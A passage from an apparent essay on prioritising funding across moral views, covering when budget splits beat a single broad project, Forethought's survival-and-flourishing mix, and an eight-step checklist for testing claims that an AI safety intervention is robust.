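On the presentist view, an equal split is worse than spending the whole budget on testing, because health charities are only about 2.4 times as good as testing. If only one project in a split has any value on a given view, the split beats the broad project only when that project is more than 1/s times as good as the broad one, where s is its share of the budget. It must be more than three times as good if it gets a third of the money, but only more than 2.25 times as good if it gets $40 million out of $90 million.

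The portfolio works because none of its projects does harm on another view. If the rules for space resources sped up settlement, and each $1 million did 40 points of harm on the suffering-focused view, the last portfolio's score on that view would fall from 1,000 to zero, and broad testing would score higher. A funder can therefore include projects that are useless on some views, but has to be much more careful about projects that are harmful on some views.

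Forethought also recommends a mix of work on survival and work on flourishing. Its model multiplies the two, so a plan that improves only survival is unlikely to be the best. Forethought thinks personal fit will often decide which of the two someone should choose as a career. Mixing the two kinds of work suits decisions about grants and careers better than a decision about a moratorium, because a moratorium affects every other project and nobody can adopt it for only one moral view.

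### A checklist for claims of robustness

Someone who hears that an AI intervention is robust across moral views can check the claim in eight steps:

1. Name the specific project. "Alignment research" could mean teaching an AI good values or making it obey its owner, and these can have opposite effects on who holds power.
2. Say which outcome becomes less likely: extinction with no successors, AI takeover, lasting tyranny or vast suffering.
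3. List the moral views and the credence in each. Include one that counts only the living and one that focuses on suffering, and record whether the project is good, neutral or harmful on each.
4. For each view, describe the most plausible way the project could backfire, such as fuelling a race, concentrating power or producing a near miss in alignment.
5. Say whether the views agree on direction, worth or rank.
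6. Count delay as well as money. If AI medicine would prevent every death, each day of delay has to cut extinction risk by about 1 in 48,000 to break even for people alive today.
7. Compare the project with a portfolio of specialised projects that costs the same, and check that nothing in the portfolio does serious harm on another view.
8. Find the estimate or credence that would reverse the verdict, and say how confident anyone can be about it.
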